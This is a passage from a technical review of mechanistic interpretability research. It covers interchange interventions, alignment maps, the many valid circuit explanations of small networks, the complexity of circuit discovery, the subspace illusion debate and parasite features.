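The largest experiments used indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The algorithm then returns the other person's name. If we replace this variable with its value from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm returns "Kristi".

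Sutter and colleagues tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained each map on a million interventions in the middle layer. Only the two largest models learned the task.

Before training, the reversible maps aligned all four models perfectly with the algorithm. The 31M and 70M models fail the task even when fully trained, yet the maps aligned them too, with lower accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training these small models compress their activations into a few directions, which would make the information harder for the map to extract. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained models or these two. But the proof uses this assumption only for interventions that change nothing.

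The 410M model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including at step 0, so its IIA does not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

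Repeating the experiment with five training seeds of the 410M model gave mostly the same results. One model never learned the task, and even complex maps failed to align another model that did. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failed alignment to poor training of the map, which is plausible because map training was unstable in other cases too. For the untrained 31M model, for example, the loss stayed flat until about step 6,000 and then suddenly dropped.

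### Existence and generalisation

One reply to the theorem is that a map may exist without being learnable. The map in the proof needs a separate entry for every combination of inputs, and Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting. Training may fail to find such a map, as it did for the algorithm that copies x₁. But the other maps worked on interventions they had not been trained on, so memorising individual examples can't explain all the results.

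How much a generalisation test reveals depends on how the test data differ from the training data. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410M model with no names shared between the two sets. Even complex maps now failed for the untrained model, while for the trained model the reversible map still aligned perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably relied on specific names, whereas the trained model contained information that the maps could also use with new names.

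This is a useful test, but it compares a trained model with an untrained one under a single algorithm, not two rival algorithms in the same model. The test inputs in the And-Or experiments were also new, and generalisation did not separate the two algorithms. Both algorithms depend only on p, q and r, so there are eight kinds of input. A map that distinguishes these kinds and sends each combination to the right output will work on new vectors whether or not the network uses the algorithm.

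### Restricting the map

If φ must be linear, the proof no longer works. An orthogonal map on 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters, too few to set a separate destination for each of 999,000 mixed pairs. This makes it much harder to achieve a high IIA by arranging the answers in advance.

Using only linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it, so a low IIA would not show that the variable is absent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in clearly non-linear, nested, "onion"-like representations. It also reports that nobody had yet found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This gives only limited support for linear maps, because most researchers had searched with linear maps, which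 are poorly suited to finding such a variable.

Linearity doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. The linear maps of Sutter and colleagues sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so the maps may also have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features.

Another option is to report IIA for maps of increasing complexity. In the experiments above on networks with a known algorithm, the correct algorithm needed only the identity map, while its rival needed a non-linear map. The 410M language model needed a complex map before training and a simpler one afterwards. In both cases the simplest successful map points to the right conclusion, and a single score from the most flexible map would have hidden the difference.

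There is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the alignment map. Suppose one algorithm has an IIA of 90% with a linear map, and another has 99% with a one-layer reversible network. Preferring the first algorithm assumes that networks encode their variables simply, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to test. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who studied probes proposed several measures that combine accuracy with complexity but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear encoding.

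### Which changes of representation are harmless

Even a correct alignment map is not unique. Suppose two coordinates of φ(h) together represent one variable, and we convert them from Cartesian to polar coordinates. If we always swap both coordinates together, the swap inserts the same activations into the network with either map. No interchange intervention on the whole pair can therefore distinguish the two maps, and it doesn't matter which one we use.

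Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determine how far this freedom extends. They divide a representation into blocks of coordinates and assign each block to one variable of a simpler causal model. The simpler model is a constructive abstraction if we can calculate each variable from its own block and setting a whole block has the same effect as setting its variable. They ask which invertible changes of the representation preserve every abstraction built on those blocks.

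We can recode each block with any invertible function and then rearrange the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

A two-bit example shows what goes wrong when a change of coordinates mixes blocks. Let x₁ and x₂ each represent one variable, and define new coordinates y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂, where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The change is invertible, but we now need both new coordinates to calculate x₁. To set x₁ to 0, we have to copy y₂ into y₁, so setting the variable no longer corresponds to setting one coordinate to a fixed value.

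Zaghw and colleagues prove that no larger class of changes works by considering the abstraction in which each variable is the complete value of its block. If a change preserves this abstraction, we can calculate every old block from a single new one. Since the overall change is invertible, each of these calculations must be too, so the change can only recode blocks and rearrange coordinates.

A change outside this class may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose four bits are split into the blocks (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), and the two variables are x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄. XORing x₃ into both x₁ and x₂ mixes the blocks, but x₃ cancels in x₁ XOR x₂, and x₃ and x₄ don't change, so both variables keep their values.

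The theorem separates harmless differences between alignment maps from those that can matter. One map made the digit network appear to add x and y first, and another made it appear to add y and z first. These maps are not related by recoding within blocks, because the same swap leads to 13 under one and 16 under the other. But the theorem doesn't establish which map is right. It assumes the blocks and a correct abstraction, and it applies only to deterministic models and to interventions on whole blocks.

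Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether an edit can be transferred between networks that represent the same variables in different coordinates. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, on synthetic data with two known concepts. Each autoencoder had two blocks of two coordinates. They edited a concept in one autoencoder and transferred the edit to others using linear maps fitted between matching blocks. The resulting outputs differed from the correct ones by at most 1.2% of the data's variance, compared with about 0.8% for ordinary reconstruction.

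Zaghw and colleagues included only four of the ten additional autoencoders, because the others did not reconstruct their inputs well enough. The architecture also matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to identify which block held which concept. For a language model, a researcher would first have to find the blocks, and a search with an unrestricted map could return blocks for any algorithm that solves the task.

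## Enumerating every valid explanation of small networks

Explanations can conflict even without flexible maps like those in the experiments above, which computed part of the algorithm themselves. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that the researchers could test every candidate explanation on a finite list.

Two explanations of the same network are incompatible if they attribute different algorithms to it (the "what") or put the same algorithm in different places (the "where"). Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts, while others choose an algorithm and then try to locate it in the network. Each of these two strategies involves one search for the "what" and one for the "where", which makes four searches.

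### Four searches on an XOR network

The main example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Each of its 18 connections can be kept or deleted, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that 85 of these circuits give the right output on all four input combinations.

The next search assigns logic gates to each circuit's neurons to interpret the circuit. For example, a smaller XOR network can have hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with output h₁ − 2h₂.

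| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To treat h₁ as a gate, we must decide which of its values count as true. It is the OR of the inputs if both 1 and 2 count as true, and their AND if only 2 does. The interpretation must also be consistent, meaning that the values of earlier gates determine the value of each later one. Reading both h₁ and h₂ as AND is inconsistent, because (0, 0) and (0, 1) then give the same gate values but different outputs. Reading h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND is consistent, since the output is 1 exactly when the OR is true and the AND is false. In the larger network, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

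The other strategy starts with the algorithm. One can build XOR from simpler gates in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁". Méloux and colleagues used only two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each such mapping with interchange interventions and counted it as perfect if its IIA was 100%. They also required mappings to be minimal, with no unnecessary parts. They still found 159 perfect minimal mappings across the two algorithms.

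### Larger networks and different training

The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. As layer width increased from 2 to 5 neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 by one count and from 8 to 3,700 by another.

Méloux and colleagues tested three changes to training that might leave fewer valid explanations, but none removed the problem of multiple explanations. They trained networks to compute several functions at once, which leaves less spare capacity. They also added noise, which could penalise fragile solutions, and trained for longer, which lowers the loss and might settle the network on one algorithm. In a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

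### Near-duplicates

Some of these explanations differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1, as when we call h₁ NOR instead of OR. With one gate for each of six hidden neurons, such swaps can turn one interpretation into 2⁶ = 64. Even if the average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit includes all these swaps, dividing it by 64 leaves about eight that aren't relabellings of one another.

Those eight may differ only in cases that never occur. In the small network above, the AND can't be true while the OR is false, so the output gate could be either "h₁ and not h₂" or "h₁ XOR h₂", which agree on every ordinary run. But suppose we copy h₂ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). The output becomes 0 − 2 = −2, which we read as 0. This matches "and not", whereas XOR would give 1. Interchange interventions can therefore rule out interpretations that pass a consistency check on ordinary runs.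 This makes the 159 mappings stronger evidence of non-uniqueness than the 45,500 interpretations.

The circuits also overlap. There are only 7 × 7 = 49 ways to keep at least one neuron in each hidden layer, so at least 36 of the 85 circuits use the same neurons as another circuit and differ only in their connections. Mappings can be near-duplicates too. If a network computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next, mappings to either layer are correct and don't contradict each other.

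The raw counts therefore overstate how many explanations conflict. But two conflicting explanations are enough to show that an explanation isn't unique. The network in which nodes A and B both copy the input X has two conflicting circuits, {A} and {B}.

### What deleting a component assumes

To test a circuit in isolation, a researcher has to choose what replaces the deleted parts. The simplest choice is zero. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) reports critics' objection that this value is somewhat arbitrary and can misrepresent what a component does within the whole network. For example, a neuron might output 1 on every input, with later layers relying on that constant. Setting it to zero can change the answer and make the neuron seem necessary, whereas replacing it with its average, which is also 1, changes nothing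 and makes it seem superfluous.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proposes a stricter test. A circuit must keep matching the network for all values that the remaining components can take over a whole region of inputs. In the network with two copies of X, {A} and {B} both fail, because each gives the wrong output if the other node is held at 1 while X is 0.

Hadad and colleagues check this condition with a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs instead of sampling points from it. They join two copies of the network, set the deleted parts of one copy to values that the other produces, and use the verifier to bound the difference in output. They use a similar method to check whether a circuit stays accurate when the input changes slightly. In their experiments on image models, circuits that had passed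 tests on samples became inaccurate after even tiny changes to the input. Stricter criteria like these can eliminate many competing explanations but don't guarantee that exactly one will remain. Méloux and colleagues recommend either strengthening the criteria or combining several.

### Whether sparsity selects a winner

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues show with a toy example that "smallest" can mean several things. The example's output is the XOR of six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. Each pair of equal components cancels, so the output is x₂. Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 give x₂.

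| Kind of circuit | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

Many circuit-discovery methods start from the whole network and remove one component at a time as long as the behaviour stays the same. Here, such a method can remove v₆ but then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. It returns five components even though one would be enough.

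The strictest criterion selects only the smallest circuit, {v₁}, which describes the full network poorly. Deleting v₂ alone changes the network's output from x₂ to x₁ XOR x₂, but someone who trusted this circuit would expect no effect.

In other cases, choosing the sparsest explanation leaves ties, as between {A} and {B}. The 159 mappings in the XOR network were already minimal, so requiring minimality rules none of them out. There is also no single measure of simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of entities an explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

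### From toy networks to large ones

XOR has only four possible inputs, and there are only 16 Boolean functions of two bits, so a fragment of a network could compute XOR by accident. Accidental matches are rarer on tasks with more possible inputs, but larger networks also have many more fragments. The results for wider networks and for MNIST suggest that the small truth table isn't the only cause of non-uniqueness.

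*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are less common when a model is confident of its answer. Researchers cannot list every circuit in models of this size, so they have to rely on samples.

### Why enumeration does not scale

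An XOR network with two hidden layers of ten neurons has 130 connections, and therefore about 10³⁹ subsets of connections. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for many questions about circuits no algorithm is efficient in every case, even if it avoids checking subsets one by one. Their results apply to multilayer perceptrons, which are used in the XOR experiments and also form part of transformers.

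| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit below a given size that works on one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that works on all inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the circuits that work on one input | #P-complete |
| Find a circuit for one input, together with one component whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time |

For an NP-complete problem, an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows one that always finds a solution quickly. Requiring a circuit to work on all inputs makes even the check hard, so this problem belongs to the higher class Σ₂ᵖ. #P is the counterpart of NP for counting solutions. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the search remains hard even when restricted to shallow networks, and that several versions of the problem have no efficient approximation under any of the five definitions they considered.

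The last task in the table is easy because it requires much less. Suppose we remove the components of a 1,000-component network in a fixed order. The network works with every component present and fails with none, so it must switch from working to failing at some step. We test the halfway point, continue with the half where the switch occurs, and repeat. About ten tests are enough to find a circuit and a component whose removal breaks it. The circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary components. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which remove one component at a time, often find only such quasi-minimal circuits.

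Instead of listing every circuit, one could look for a set of neurons that overlaps with all of them, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. Deleting this set disables every circuit. In the network with two copies of X, the necessary circuit among the internal nodes is {A, B}. However, finding a small necessary circuit is also NP-hard. It is more practical to check whether deletions within a short list of suspected neurons affect the output, because the computation required depends mainly on the length of the list.

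These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network could be much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that one can translate the NP-complete problems into Boolean satisfiability, which has good solvers. These solvers could help find individual circuits, but they don't make it easy to count them all.

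### The case against requiring uniqueness

If all the valid explanations of a model predict the same outputs and the same effects for every edit anyone wants to make, choosing between them makes no practical difference. Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for prediction and control.

It may not even be clear what a single best explanation would be. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety.

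Physicists also use different formulations of the same theory. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, Lagrangian mechanics starts from ½mv² − ½kx², and Hamiltonian mechanics from p²/2m + ½kx², where x is the position, v the velocity and p the momentum. Both lead to the same equation of motion, in which mass times acceleration equals −kx. The relation p = mv translates one formulation into the other, so no measurement of the motion can distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues consider it possible that explanations of networks are similarly underdetermined.

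The analogy works for some of the rival explanations. The reading of h₁ and h₂ as OR and AND translates exactly into one that uses NOR and NAND. But {A} and {B} don't translate into each other, because they predict different outputs if we force A to 1 while X is 0. Whether this disagreement matters depends on whether anyone will make that intervention.

### The case for a single answer

Someone who wants to know how a network works can't accept both of two accounts that attribute different steps to it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

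If a regulator asks whether a model uses a protected attribute in an intermediate step, the answer shouldn't depend on which valid circuit the analyst found. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines this problem for explanations filed with a regulator, varied seven analytic choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so at least some of the differences between them matter.

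Non-uniqueness can also undermine prediction. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues note that explanations that fit the observed data equally well may diverge arbitrarily on new data, and that the risk of finding a spurious explanation grows with the number and complexity of the candidates. Even a reader who cares only about prediction therefore needs some evidence that the explanations that fit the data also agree on the cases that matter.

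Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between rivals by their "explanatory virtues", such as simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that weren't available when the explanation was made. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change raises the score

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity.

These criteria can reject many bad explanations, but they don't guarantee that only one will remain. The score can have several local maxima, and it is the same for {A} and {B}. Fruitfulness can help if the new data include interventions.

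### Explanatory faithfulness

The strongest claim to uniqueness comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's concept of an "ur-explanation", the idealised account of a model's behaviour in terms of its own learned structures. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. For the maximum network, "compare and copy" is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

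Their argument that there is such a target adapts the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice:

1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle unless their internal representations captured real structure, so there is something to explain.
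2. Suppose an explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations play the roles it assigns to them. This would be a miracle unless the explanation was approximately faithful to the ur-explanation.

They conclude that the ur-explanation is well defined and unique. The argument gives a good reason to believe that trained networks contain structure, but it supports uniqueness less well. If many incompatible explanations pass a test, a false one can pass it without a miracle. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations with perfect IIA in small networks, and Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can give any algorithm for a task a perfect score. The second step of the argument therefore needs tests that false explanations rarely pass.

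Matching activations doesn't determine the right level of detail either. A record of every calculation in the network matches perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Even if a network has one true computation, readers may need different summaries of it for different purposes. This would reconcile their claim of uniqueness with their view that the best explanation depends on the reader, although summaries that contradict each other couldn't all be faithful.

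### Comparing interpretations up to equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Sun and Toneva proposed comparing sets of networks instead of looking for a unique description of one network. An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. If two circuits or network designs implement the same interpretation, we no longer have to choose between them.

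Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their algorithm, Congruity, compares two networks without interpreting either:

1. Take a network and create two variants of it by changing components that don't affect the behaviour under study. These variants should share its interpretation.
2. Check whether the hidden activations of one variant are at least as similar to those of the other variant as to those of a variant of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
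3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat the procedure n times.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its sibling about half the time. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the number of comparisons, out of 2n, in which the sibling was at least as close. The score is 1 if s is exactly half of the comparisons and 0 if s is all of them.

Sun and Toneva tested Congruity on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

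They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The high scores within families suggest that an interpretation of a small Pythia model could apply to a much larger one. But some pairs from different families also had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva couldn't explain. The families also differ in their training data, which may account for some of the gap. The permutation test is better evidence that Congruity detects algorithms, because the true algorithms are known in that test.

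Sun and Toneva also proved upper and lower bounds that relate the similarity of activations to the distance between interpretations. The upper bound becomes uninformative when the implementations of an interpretation differ greatly, either because the interpretation is very abstract or because any alignment map is allowed.

Congruity can show that two networks probably work in the same way without showing how they work. It also depends on knowing which components are safe to change. In the language-model experiment, Sun and Toneva changed components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had identified. If those circuits aren't unique, the list of safe changes depends on which circuits were found. For example, someone who had found only the circuit {A} would wrongly treat B as safe to change.

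## Successful interventions through pathways the network does not use

A sufficiently flexible alignment map can pass interchange interventions by computing the answers itself. A rotation is far too limited to do that, but it can still mislead. If changing some activations produces the predicted output, then the later layers respond to those activations, but the network may never produce such activations when it runs normally.

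### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied swaps along a single direction. If v is a unit vector, and b and s are the activations for the base and source inputs, the swap replaces b with

b + (v·s − v·b) v.

For this to change the output as intended, the two inputs must differ along v, and the output must depend on v. The illusion arises when v gets these two properties from different directions. One direction is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it stays nearly constant across inputs but would change the output if moved.

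The smallest example is a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third passes x to the output. Let the base be 1, the source 5, and v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source.
2. Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
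3. The swap adds 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0), to the base activations. The result is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

Swapping only the third neuron also gives 5, so we can't tell from the outputs which of the two directions normally carries x. Makelov and colleagues proved that an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions has the largest effect. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the shift along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α · sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees.

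### The experiment on GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the name-completion task from earlier sections. Previous research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. These heads write this signal to the residual stream, the running sum to which every component adds its output, and heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little to the task.

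Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction in the MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names and a new template. The table shows how much each swap lowered the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the original value. A value above 100% means that the network favours the wrong name on average. Brackets show the share of predictions that flipped to the wrong name.

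| What the swap replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| All activations at that location | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and replacing all the activations even makes the network slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something downstream, so for the second row Makelov and colleagues kept the part that affects the three heads most responsible for copying the name.

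An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search with random MLP weights, adding the resulting change in output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the original. This suggests that such directions exist because of where the MLP sits in the network, regardless of what it has learned.

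### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They mainly argue that a faithful representation may lie partly in disconnected directions, because nothing forces the earlier layers to avoid them. Removing the disconnected part could therefore weaken a faithful direction too. They test this removal on the small network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries x, and report that the neuron keeps only 20% of its effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

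This figure results from a missing rescaling step. The part of the neuron's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), whose length is only 0.45. Wu and colleagues use this vector as it is, although the swap formula requires a unit vector. They expect rescaling to increase the loss, but it eliminates the loss and restores the output to 5. Even with rescaling, the test is useless in this network because only one direction affects the output. Every direction with any effect has the same relevant part after rescaling, so (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes as easily as the third neuron does. In GPT-2's MLP, up to 768 dimensions affect the output, so the test can distinguish directions there.

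Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Log-odds can halve without changing the prediction, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components usually share a signal, so moving the log-odds halfway with one component matters. Both points are fair, but neither explains why one direction should have a large effect when the whole MLP has none.

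The reply is more convincing about another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair probably won't work for other facts, and that it supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues' search reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

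How to describe the MLP remains in dispute. In the small network, a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 4 to the output, and a swap along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 4. We could describe these as two real pathways that always cancel, or say that there is no pathway through the first two neurons. Makelov and colleagues accept that both descriptions fit. They consider cancellation less likely in GPT-2, partly because random weights give the same result, and partly because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain a cancelling pair.

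### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if we split an activation vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest cancels at least some of it. In GPT-2's MLP, the learned direction contributes 46.7% and the whole vector −8%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

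A search that rewards larger effects will tend to select one part of the state and leave out whatever opposes it. DAS usually works this way. The version in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, minimises a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, just before the output, directions trained with this loss had larger effects than the whole state on almost all tasks. For a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction had three times the effect of the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, training the direction to match the whole-state effect.

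Because a direction can have a larger effect than the whole state, we can't treat a larger effect as better evidence. Such an excess doesn't prove that the direction is misleading, though, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had one (140.7% against 123.6%).

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, whose authors include the four who proved the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps, describes a broader problem. It concerns two kinds of direction:

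- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature. Inputs with the feature have a component above a threshold d along this direction, and the others have one below −d.
- A steering direction controls an output. If the component along it is above a threshold t, the network gives one answer, and if it is below −t, the network gives the other.

A parasite feature is a combination of the two that makes a feature seem to control an output, although the network processes them independently.

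Suppose a language model chooses between "is" and "are" using a coordinate for grammatical number, which is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones. We add a neuron that is −2 for masculine subjects and +2 for feminine ones, and give it no outgoing weights, so the model's outputs stay the same. The activations, written as (gender, number), are (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman".

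We now swap the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. The components are −3/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by 4/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2) to the base and gives (0, 1). This changes the number coordinate from −1 to +1, so the model continues "the man" with "are", although both subjects are singular. The opposite swap turns (2, −1) into (0, −3), and the model still outputs "is". Gender therefore appears to determine the verb through a neuron that has no connection to the output.

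### When a linear map can join the two directions

The example depends on the gender neuron's large range. If the neuron's values were ±1, the diagonal swap would move the number coordinate only from −1 to 0, and no other angle would move it further. A general linear map avoids this limit because it can measure the difference between two inputs along one direction and add any multiple of it along another.

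Let k be the distance that the activations move along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. Two requirements limit k:

- **Different classes:** The inputs differ by more than 2d. The swap must carry the base past the steering threshold wherever it starts, so a move of m + t is enough, where m is the largest component of any input along the steering direction.
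- **Same class:** The inputs differ by at most some spread r. The swap must not change the answer, so the move must be smaller than g, the smallest distance between any input and a steering threshold.

A suitable linear map exists if the two directions are not parallel and some k satisfies

(m + t)/(2d) < k < g/r.

In the example, m is 1 and we can set t to 0.5. The swap then requires k to be above about 0.38 if the gender neuron has values of ±2, and above about 0.75 if it has values of ±1. The diagonal swap has k = ½, so it works only with the ±2 neuron. There is no upper limit on k here, because inputs of the same gender don't differ along the gender neuron.

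The proof also assumes that the network's outputs without intervention agree with the algorithm's, though the theorem does not list this assumption. For example, if "the woman" is both base and source, the intervention changes nothing and the model outputs "is", whereas an algorithm that derives number from gender would output "are".

### Gender and verb number in real models

In the first experiment, the researchers trained maps to make the gender of a singular subject control the number of the verb in Pythia-1B. They compared rotations with a slightly larger class of maps, which rotate the activations, apply an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates and swap one of them. They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. When both subjects in a pair had the same gender, the target was no change, which avoids the problem of the missing assumption.

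Many continuations are grammatical, so the researchers measured the change in log-odds between plural and singular verbs instead of accuracy. The larger class had strong effects across layers, and rotations had weaker ones. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best values were 2.83 for the larger class and 2.03 for rotations, which multiply the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well (2.53 against 2.46 for the larger class).

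To examine a map, the researchers moved activations to many points in its two-dimensional space and recorded the model's outputs. In Pythia, masculine and feminine subjects differed along one diagonal, but the model's choice of verb changed along the other. With a map trained on the genuine link between subject number and verb number, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions where the model produced the matching verbs.

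### The carry in two-digit addition

That parasite feature is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that gender determines verb number. The second experiment used a plausible hypothesis from *MIB*, that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. If we copy the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

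Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of these sums, but rotations could not align it with the carry variable. The slightly larger class succeeded, with its best result at layer 20. The researchers trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 new ones, so memorised examples can't explain the success. They then ran two controls:
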